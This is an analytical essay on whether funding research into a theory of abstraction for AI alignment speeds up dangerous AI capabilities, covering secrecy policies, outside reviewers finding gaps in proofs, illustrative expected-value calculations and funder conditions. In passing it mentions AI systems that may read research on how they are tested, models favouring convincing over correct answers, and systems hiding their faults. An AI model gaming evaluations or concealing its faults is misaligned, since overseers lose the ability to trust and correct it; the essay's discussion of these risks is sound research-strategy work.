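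Moving a project from secret to private requires the agreement of all its members and the coordinator, Leahy. Making a private project public requires the agreement of every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Some readers of the policy objected that the coordinator could delay a project by months just by being busy, and that a secret would become harder to release as more people joined. If each of ten members had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, for example, a harmless result would stay secret 65% of the time.

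Outsiders can't easily tell whether the policy worked, because a company that had kept every dangerous discovery secret would look much like one that had never made any. One reader asked for a report after six months, but noted that writing one might leak something. The policy influenced at least one other group. Leake, in *Orthogonal*, called it a sensible precedent and planned to publish the organisation's work by default as unlisted posts, which don't appear in the forum's public listings.

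Sharing a result with only a few people helps keep it secret, but it also makes mistakes harder to find. If each reader independently has a 10% chance of noticing an error, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five readers will notice it, and a 96% chance with 30 readers. Many readers skip the proofs, so a theorist may need a large audience to get even a few who check them carefully.

### What outside readers found

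Wentworth's research on abstraction shows how useful such readers can be. Jenner, Lang and Chan wrote out precise versions of theorems that he had mostly sketched, and learned from him that one of the proof sketches was wrong. Wentworth said he had avoided formal detail because he didn't yet know the right way to state the results. That was reasonable, but it made the gaps harder for others to see.

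Soares found another gap. He had pursued much the same idea at MIRI without success, so he was unusually well placed to check Wentworth's version. When they flew together, delays stretched the journey to about 36 hours. Soares spent much of it questioning Wentworth, and they continued the discussion online.

He discovered that Wentworth had been treating two claims as one. The first is that distant parts of a system share only a little information. The second is that an observer of the system can summarise what they have learned about this shared information in a few numbers. Both are true of the bent coin. Two batches of flips have only its bias in common, and a person estimating the bias from 1,000 flips needs to remember only the number of heads.

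A lighthouse example shows how the first claim can be true when the second is false. A lighthouse one kilometre offshore sends out flashes in random directions. Sensors along a straight coast record where each flash lands, and an observer wants to work out which point on the coast is directly opposite the lighthouse. That position is a single number, and once the observer knows it, knowing where some flashes landed doesn't help predict where the others did. But no summary shorter than the full list of 1,000 landing points preserves all their information about the position. The average, for example, is no better an estimate than a single landing point, because a few flashes land extremely far away.

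Wentworth had hoped to extend an old theorem in statistics, which assumes that a short summary of the data exists and concludes that the data follow a fairly simple family of formulas. Soares objected that most of the result came from that assumption, and that a theory of abstraction ought to explain when short summaries exist and when they take little effort to compute. Wentworth agreed that the missing explanation was a "great big gap in the current theorems" and said he hadn't been paying enough attention to it.

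The gap may be less serious for a theory that allows approximations. In the lighthouse example, the median of 1,000 landing points gives an estimate about as precise as the best possible method would get from 810. But someone still has to show when a good approximation exists. The answer would also interest capabilities researchers, because a learner with limited memory needs this kind of approximate summary.

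Soares also objected that one theorem worked only for infinitely many variables. Wentworth wanted to use it to explain concepts such as "window", but the world has only finitely many windows. Jenner and colleagues raised a similar problem. Wentworth agreed with them but said he had already been working on it for a couple of months, so the finite results that followed were not due entirely to the critics. He later admitted that the finite case had been harder than he expected.

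A physicist who read the review by Jenner and colleagues noticed a connection with quantum mechanics. The physicist looks for facts that are copied in many separate places, much as a natural latent must be recoverable from each part of a system. Physicists in that field also have to decide which variables to use, and several choose ones that respect distance in space. Wentworth uses a similar argument to explain why different minds would divide the world into the same parts.

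Some of these benefits didn't require full publication. Soares found the gap in private conversation, and any sensible list of trusted researchers would have included him, though nobody making that list would have thought of the physicist. Publication also doesn't guarantee careful criticism. Soares hadn't seen anyone else reduce Wentworth's claims to small, checkable examples, and he left his own review unfinished for about a year before publishing it in rough form.

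These corrections came while the theory was too incomplete for companies to use, so openness helped Wentworth a lot and apparently carried very little risk. The case for openness would be weaker if he had a fast method for finding abstractions in real data. Outsiders could still find mistakes in it, but engineers could also use it before anyone corrected the proofs.

### Keeping secrets while using AI tools

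Hobbhahn and Chan worried in 2023 that future AI systems would read published research about how people test them. Since then, researchers have also begun using AI systems in their unpublished work. Das and Chaudhari, for example, used Anthropic's coding agent to check their proofs about LeJEPA.

Suppose a mathematician develops an unpublished method with the help of a company's AI tool, and the company later announces a result that uses the same method. Outsiders would have no easy way to check whether the company found the method independently or got it from the mathematician's use of the tool.

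For most scientists, the main danger would be losing credit for a discovery, but an alignment researcher with a dangerous result may want to keep it from the company that runs the tool. Even if the company promises not to look at the work, the researcher can't check that it keeps the promise, and a copy may remain on the company's computers.

Conjecture designed its list of named individuals for secrets that people tell each other. A group that wanted the same protection now would also need rules about which AI tools its members could use. Members could run a downloadable model on their own machines, or do the most sensitive work without AI. Either choice might slow them down, and the disadvantage of secrecy will grow as the best commercial tools improve.

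## Does the risk change the case for funding the research?

A funder considering research on abstraction has to weigh how much a working theory would help alignment against how much sooner it would bring dangerous AI. Nobody has measured either, but a calculation with invented figures can still show which unknowns matter most. The research's small chance of success is less reassuring than one might expect.

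### An illustrative calculation

Suppose the research has a 5% chance of producing a working theory. If it does, the theory cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 4 percentage points, perhaps from 30% to 26%. But companies also use it to build dangerous AI 6 months sooner, and each lost month of preparation adds 0.3 points to the risk. These figures are illustrative.

The lost time costs 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 points, which leaves a net gain of 2.2 points if the research succeeds. Multiplying this by the 5% chance of success gives an expected gain of 0.11 points. As a formula,

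expected gain = p(B − hT)

where p is the chance of success, B is the benefit to alignment, T is the number of months lost and h is the harm from losing each one. Funding does more harm than good when h is greater than B/T, which here is 4/6, or about 0.67 points a month.

| Assumption changed | Fall in risk if the research succeeds | Expected fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 points | 0.11 points |
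| 1% chance of success instead of 5% | 2.2 points | 0.02 points |
| 12 months lost instead of 6 | 0.4 points | 0.02 points |
| Each lost month costs 1 point instead of 0.3 | −2.0 points | −0.10 points |
| Theory cuts risk by 1 point instead of 4 | −0.8 points | −0.04 points |

An expected gain of 0.11 percentage points is about a 1 in 900 chance of preventing a catastrophe. A grant of, say, $40,000 would be a very low price for that chance, so the funder mainly needs to know whether the gain is above zero.

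A low chance of success doesn't change whether abstraction research is harmful on balance, because p multiplies the benefit and the harm equally. If p falls from 5% to 1%, both shrink to a fifth of their former size, and a project that was harmful on balance still is. Whether the research is worth funding therefore depends on how the benefit B compares with the harm hT.

The formula also assumes that the research either succeeds fully or produces nothing, which favors funding it. An incomplete theory might help companies compress their models long before anyone could trust it to set an AI's goal. Suppose there is a separate 10% chance that the research produces something useful only to companies, resulting in a loss of 3 months. The expected harm from this is 0.1 × 3 × 0.3 = 0.09 points, which reduces the overall gain from 0.11 to 0.02. If the chance of full success were 4% instead of 5%,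 the gain would disappear. A lower chance of success now weakens the case for funding, because it reduces the expected benefit without reducing this harm.

### How much harm does a lost month do?

How much a lost month matters depends on what people would have done with it. Many people can share some kinds of alignment work, such as testing existing models, so a larger team can make up for a shorter deadline. Other work has to happen in order, because nobody can start on the second problem until someone has understood the first. If a chain of such problems will take eight years and dangerous AI is nine years away, losing 6 months still leaves enough time, but losing 18 months doesn't, however many people join.

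Some people think faster progress in AI capabilities would do little harm, or even help. *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position* uses the example of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that gave confident nonsense when it didn't know the answer. A company that only wants an accurate product still has to fix this, so it has to solve a simple form of deception as part of its ordinary commercial work.

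*Anti-Slop Interventions?* makes a related argument about AI systems that help with alignment research. Language models still tend to give a convincing answer over a correct one. If the first AI systems capable of alignment research do the same, their solutions may look right but be wrong. Making models more coherent would advance capabilities, but it might also prevent this failure, so the interests of companies and alignment researchers partly overlap.

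If these arguments are right, h is small and the illustrative project looks better. If h were −0.1, meaning that each month of acceleration reduced risk slightly, spillover would add to the project's benefit and the gain on success would be 4.6 points. But both arguments concern faults that somebody eventually notices. A company has a reason to fix false answers because customers complain about them, but it has much less reason to fix faults that its system hides. Hidden faults are the main reason for wanting a theory of abstraction.

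Andrea Miotti's *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* (2023), which Conjecture also published on its own site, takes the opposite view. Miotti thinks that speeding up public progress towards AGI should seem obviously bad to anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from unaligned AGI. There may be exceptions, but the case for one should be overwhelming. Investors, journals and the press all reward capability gains, so people will find plausible excuses for pursuing them more easily than counterarguments.

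A critic who had worked on alignment at DeepMind replied that alignment researchers mostly feel other pressures. They are uncomfortable about contributing to a danger, their friends disapprove of capabilities work, and many of them like mathematical puzzles. A liking for puzzles might lead a theorist to think a beautiful theory is more useful to alignment than it is, though it wouldn't tempt anyone to build a more powerful model.

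### Does early progress compound?

Miotti also argues that a small advance now can have a large effect later, because progress builds on itself. In the comments, Miotti gives the example of a discovery that attracts $2 billion of extra investment. If the money grows by 20% a year, it becomes about $12 billion after ten years.

The critic answered that compounding makes no difference if capabilities grow exponentially. Let C₀ be the present level and k the growth rate, so that the level after time t is

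C(t) = C₀e^(kt)

A discovery that immediately raises capabilities by a fraction g brings every later level forward by ln(1 + g)/k. If capabilities double every year, a 10% improvement saves about seven weeks, whether it comes now or five years from now. In the investment example, $2 billion might be 2% of the total today. If all the investment grows at the same rate, that share is still 2% in ten years.

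Another commenter agreed about the exponential case but thought early progress might matter more if growth were hyperbolic. In a simple model of this kind, capabilities grow in proportion to their square, perhaps because better AI helps people build the next AI faster:

dC/dt = kC²

The time left before capabilities shoot up without limit is 1/(kC), so a 10% improvement removes one eleventh of it. That is about 11 months if ten years remain, but about one month if one year remains. A funder who believes this model should worry much more about a theory that companies could use soon than about one they could use only shortly before capabilities shoot up.

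Nobody in the exchange claimed to know which curve is right. Miotti said more equations wouldn't be a good use of time, since nobody understands progress well enough to model it properly. The critic thought writing the equations down would show how unreasonable the original picture was. The picture's "slight" increase represented as much progress as the rest of the field would make in a third to a half of the remaining time.

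### Helping alignment more than capabilities

The principle of differential progress is to advance protective technology faster than the technology it protects against. Many alignment researchers accept some version of it. Some defend their projects by saying that the work helps alignment more than it helps capabilities, but that isn't enough to show that a project reduces risk.

A project can help alignment twice as much as capabilities and still make things worse. Suppose alignment needs ten more years of work and dangerous AI is twelve years away, which leaves a margin of two years. A project saves a year of alignment work and brings dangerous AI six months closer. If the saved year was part of the longest chain of problems that must be solved in order, alignment now takes nine years and the margin grows to two and a half. If other people could have done that work in parallel, alignment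 still takes ten years and the margin shrinks to one and a half.

One of the better arguments for funding a theory of abstraction is that the work may need to start early. If Wentworth is right that most plans will get stuck without one, work on the theory shortens the longest series of steps that must be done in order, and money spent later can't make up for a late start. If he is wrong, the theory may save work that others could have done another way.

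*Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* criticises a different plan, to make AI systems better at the skills that alignment research needs, such as philosophical reasoning. The post argues that ordinary AI research needs many of the same skills. Current systems are unreliable when nobody can check the answer, and fixing this would help both kinds of researcher. Even a method that looks narrow can have wider effects. Asking a model to "think step by step", which seemed a harmless way to get more careful answers, helped lead to today's reasoning models.

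The post favors direct work on alignment, on the grounds that it would probably spill over less into capabilities, but warns that RLHF began as work of this kind. A theory of abstraction is only partly direct work on alignment, because its purpose is to find and set an AI's goals but it would do this by explaining how learners represent the world.

The post also warns supporters of the theory against an inconsistency. Some people say their research is tractable because companies have neglected it, then say it can't speed companies up because they have already found everything that is easy to find. Both claims could be true only if the research had little overlap with capabilities. Wentworth doesn't make this mistake, since he has said that a team with the understanding alignment requires could easily build AGI.

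### Would somebody find the theory anyway?

The formula should count only the difference that a grant makes. A grant's effect on capabilities can be small even when the theory is powerful.

Suppose the theory gives companies a one-off gain worth six months of ordinary progress. If nobody else would ever find the theory, funding the research brings dangerous AI six months closer. But if companies would have found it themselves a year later, and dangerous AI is still several years away, the funding doesn't change when dangerous AI arrives, because companies would have had the same gain by then. It does give alignment researchers an extra year to use the theory.

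The result is slightly worse if the theory speeds up all later research. If it makes progress 10% faster, having it a year early brings dangerous AI forward by about a month. At 0.3 points a month, the extra year would have to be worth at least 0.3 points to alignment.

A commenter under Miotti's post wrote that this argument assumes others are extremely likely to make the discovery, and that making it early has no lasting effects, such as attracting investment or giving people more time to build on it. Miotti doesn't trust the argument at all. Few researchers work at the frontier, so an idea that seems obvious to one may not occur to the others for years. And if every alignment researcher excused a small acceleration this way, the accelerations would add up.

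Until recently, it was reasonable to think that no one would develop a theory this obscure before its few enthusiasts did. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of alignment research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work full time on natural abstractions. If ten people each work 2,000 hours a year, that is 20,000 hours of research a year.

AI companies can now put far more effort than that into a mathematical problem. Their systems prove major theorems, and 1,000 agents running for a day would put in 24,000 hours. An agent's hour isn't equivalent to one of Wentworth's, but a company that decided to study abstraction could soon do more work on it than the whole existing field. It could also test the results quickly, because AI systems have become good at choosing and running experiments.

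This makes rediscovery more likely, but it also means companies need the theory less. If AI systems can choose good experiments, trial and error becomes even more productive, and a company may reach better representations without understanding why they work. Alignment researchers can't rely on trial and error as heavily, so the theory would remain useful to them. Both effects reduce the harm from funding more than they reduce the benefit.

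### Who would finish a formalised theory?

A company can't set agents to work on a theory of abstraction until somebody has stated what the agents should prove. In *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, Ruthenis doubted that language models had yet found conceptually new mathematics, rather than combining known pieces in predictable ways. Ruthenis accepted that enough training and computing power ought to solve any well-defined problem in principle, but pointed out that a program generating random proofs would eventually solve it too. The amount of computing power needed is what matters in practice. AI systems now prove major theorems, so even a hard problem may need only a practical amount of computing power once someone has stated it precisely.

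Africa made a similar distinction in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (March 2026), arguing that AI was rapidly taking over the technical execution of alignment research. The main obstacles, in Africa's view, were turning vague concerns into precise questions and judging which questions were worth asking. Africa expected people to remain necessary for these tasks for at least another 18 months, and so recommended that funders spend less on carrying out research and more on experienced people who can choose its direction.

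This strengthens the case for paying theorists like Wentworth, Lorell and Ruthenis, because their scarce contribution is deciding what to prove. It also increases the possible spillover to AI capabilities. If companies have plenty of AI agents but no good statement of the problem, a theorist who publishes one gives them the missing part.

In *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis suggests that mathematical AI could finish the agenda once it is formalised, and sees this as a reason for optimism because such AI would probably arrive before AI that could kill everyone. Without that help, the plan would take three to five years on a hopeful estimate or up to a decade on a pessimistic one, which might be too slow if AI advances rapidly.

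The speed-up would favour whoever had the best mathematical AI and the most computing power. If the formal statement were public, a large AI company would almost certainly benefit most. Ruthenis could use commercial models too, but the companies have stronger ones that they haven't released, and a private researcher can't easily run thousands of agents. Keeping the statement private would help only if Ruthenis could solve the problem without showing it to a company's AI.

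A company might still give the result to its alignment team first, but its capabilities researchers would have an obvious use for a method that made training more efficient. The alignment team would need time to check that the theory's concepts were reliable in unusual cases, while the capabilities researchers could find out within days whether a model's test scores had improved.

### Who would use it first?

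*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* argues that safety research in general could leave a more reckless company in the lead, unless governments require every company to use the research. Without regulation, reckless companies can ignore it and get ahead of cautious ones, which adopt it and slow down. Companies with better AI also improve it faster, so the lead tends to grow.

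The argument assumes that safety research slows its users down. Some uses of a theory of abstraction would do that, such as checking every important concept in a model before releasing it, but others would speed up training. A cautious company would probably adopt both kinds, while a reckless one would adopt only those that speed up training. The theory could then widen the gap between them even though both had access to the same research.

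The illustrative calculation can include which company uses the theory first. Suppose the theory cuts risk by 4 points if a careful company is first, but by only 1 point if a reckless company is, and the 6 lost months add 1.8 points either way. The research then reduces risk on balance if the chance that a careful company is first is above 27%. If each lost month adds 0.5 points instead of 0.3, that threshold rises to 67%. A fairly small disagreement about the value of time can therefore lead to a large disagreement about how much one needs to trust the leading companies.

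Even careful companies might respond to progress on safety by releasing systems too soon. Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) distinguishes safety problems that company leaders and policymakers can recognise from those they are likely to miss. Leaders probably won't release a system while they can see a serious unsolved problem, so solving the visible problems brings the release forward and leaves less time for the hidden ones. Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems may have little value or even do harm, much like capabilities research.

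A theory of abstraction could have either effect. Suppose a company can see that its AI sometimes pursues the wrong goal, and the theory lets it set the goal directly. The company might then release the AI sooner, even though nobody has worked out which goals are safe to set. But a reliable test of an AI's concepts might reveal a problem that leaders had missed. Dai thinks exposing a hidden problem is almost as good as solving it.

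One commenter doubted that leaders would stop even for problems they could see. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. If leaders ignore visible problems, solving those problems won't bring deployment forward by much. This weakens Dai's objection to useful safety work, but it also makes unsafe deployment more likely.

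Another commenter was suspicious of any argument that people shouldn't make a good change because others will respond badly to it. This commenter thought capabilities research was different, because it directly builds something dangerous. Someone replied by asking about a theoretical advance that would be very useful for capabilities but wouldn't itself build a more capable AI. A theory of abstraction would be such an advance. Its harm, like that of solving a visible problem, would depend on what other people did with it, so a funder can't judge the theory without guessing how companies will behave.

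### What funders have said

No funder seems to have publicly addressed spillover into AI capabilities from abstraction research specifically. That includes the Long-Term Future Fund, which has funded most of this research, and Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy.

One of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantmakers has written that its evaluators are fairly conscious of the general risk of advancing capabilities, though they probably differ over how much weight to give it. The fund makes fairly small grants. Its *May 2021* (2021) reported 27 grants totaling $1.65 million, an average of about $61,000.

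Government money comes with more supervision. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) leads an international group of funders that offered up to £1 million for alignment research through *The Alignment Project*. *Our priority research areas* lists two main goals, one of which is to design AI systems that don't attempt dangerous actions in the first place. A theory of abstraction might help with that. Shortlisted applicants spent four weeks developing their proposals with a research sponsor. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says that successful applicants are normally paid monthly in arrears, provided they report on agreed milestones. Applications have closed, and AISI said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

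Milestones don't suit this kind of theory well. Wentworth and Lorell worked on their image editor for months without a clear result, and a theorist may spend a year finding out that a definition is wrong. But regular reports could help a funder notice when the work was becoming useful to companies.

Ruthenis's search for money shows how few funders there are. Ruthenis said in 2025 that $40,000 would cover a year's work. But Ruthenis also said that alignment funders increasingly preferred research on language models, and that probably only the Long-Term Future Fund would pay. If the fund changed its priorities, Ruthenis would be "completely at sea". Ruthenis also uses a forum profile to request contributions of $1,000 or more.

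The difficulty doesn't seem to have much to do with spillover. A donor on Manifund, a website where people fund individual projects, liked the idea of a readable world model with no agent attached, but mainly doubted whether theory was as useful as experiments. The donor didn't mention capabilities when explaining the donation. Early experimental results would reassure someone with that doubt, but they would also make the work interesting to AI companies.

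More money could speed up AI capabilities as well as the research itself. Ruthenis could usefully spend up to $1 million a year by hiring ten mathematicians and machine-learning engineers to explore many speculative ideas. One theorist can keep a dangerous result private fairly easily, but a team of eleven would need formal rules to do the same and would probably produce working code much sooner.

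### Three positions a funder could take

Since funders haven't debated the question in public, the case for each position has to come from more general arguments about alignment research.

A funder could support the work openly and let the researchers decide what to publish. This makes sense if dangerous AI is far enough away for the theory to mature first, if companies are unlikely to use early results, and if outside criticism is valuable. The record so far fits these conditions quite well. The published theorems are too far from a practical method to have made much difference to companies, and outside readers have found real mistakes. But the funder would rely on the researchers to recognise when these conditions no longer held, and the researchers have an interest in continuing.

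A funder who agrees with Miotti might refuse to support the work at all. The illustrative gain of 0.11 points wouldn't meet Miotti's standard of overwhelming evidence, because small changes in the assumptions make it negative. Other alignment projects may also offer similar benefits with less spillover. *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* argues on these grounds that improving AI's research skills is an unnecessary risk when other projects look just as promising, though it doesn't claim that such work is certainly harmful.

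The argument is weaker against a theory of abstraction, because there is no clear, equally promising alternative. Testing present-day models has less spillover, but it may never explain the goals of a much more powerful system. Refusing a grant also does little to stop someone else from discovering the theory. If a company finds it a few years later, the refusal will have deprived alignment researchers of that extra time while barely setting companies back.

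The remaining position is to fund the research with conditions. *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* recommends that people doing dual-use work invite critics to examine their plans and write down in advance how they will handle dangerous information. Writing the policy early is sensible because someone who has just made an exciting discovery is in a poor position to judge its risks.

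For a theory of abstraction, the funding conditions could depend on the type of result. A researcher could publish proofs and simple examples freely, but agree to consult two or three outsiders before releasing a fast method that works on real data, or a formal statement precise enough for mathematical AI to finish. The funder could pay for the second stage only after the consultation. These conditions would impose almost no burden while the theory remained impractical, and would take effect at about the point where T in the formula started to grow.

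Funders may find it hard to stop a project. *When is AI safety research harmful?* prompted a discussion of the idea that people should continue uncertain safety research because stopping it later is easier than restarting it. One commenter thought stopping was often harder, because people who earn their living from a line of research resist ending it, especially if only they understand it well enough to judge whether it is worthwhile. Abstraction research has so few experts that almost any qualified reviewer will be a colleague or friend of the applicant. A funder would do better to set the stopping point before the first payment and include at least one reviewer from another field.

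Conditions also work only while the researcher needs the money. Ruthenis's dependence on one fund is uncomfortable for Ruthenis, but it would give the fund considerable influence over what gets published. If five funders supported the work separately and one imposed no conditions, a researcher who disliked the others' terms could take that funder's money. Salaries are around $40,000 a year, so a single enthusiastic donor would be enough to support a researcher. Funders who want conditions would therefore need to agree on them with each other as well as with the researcher.
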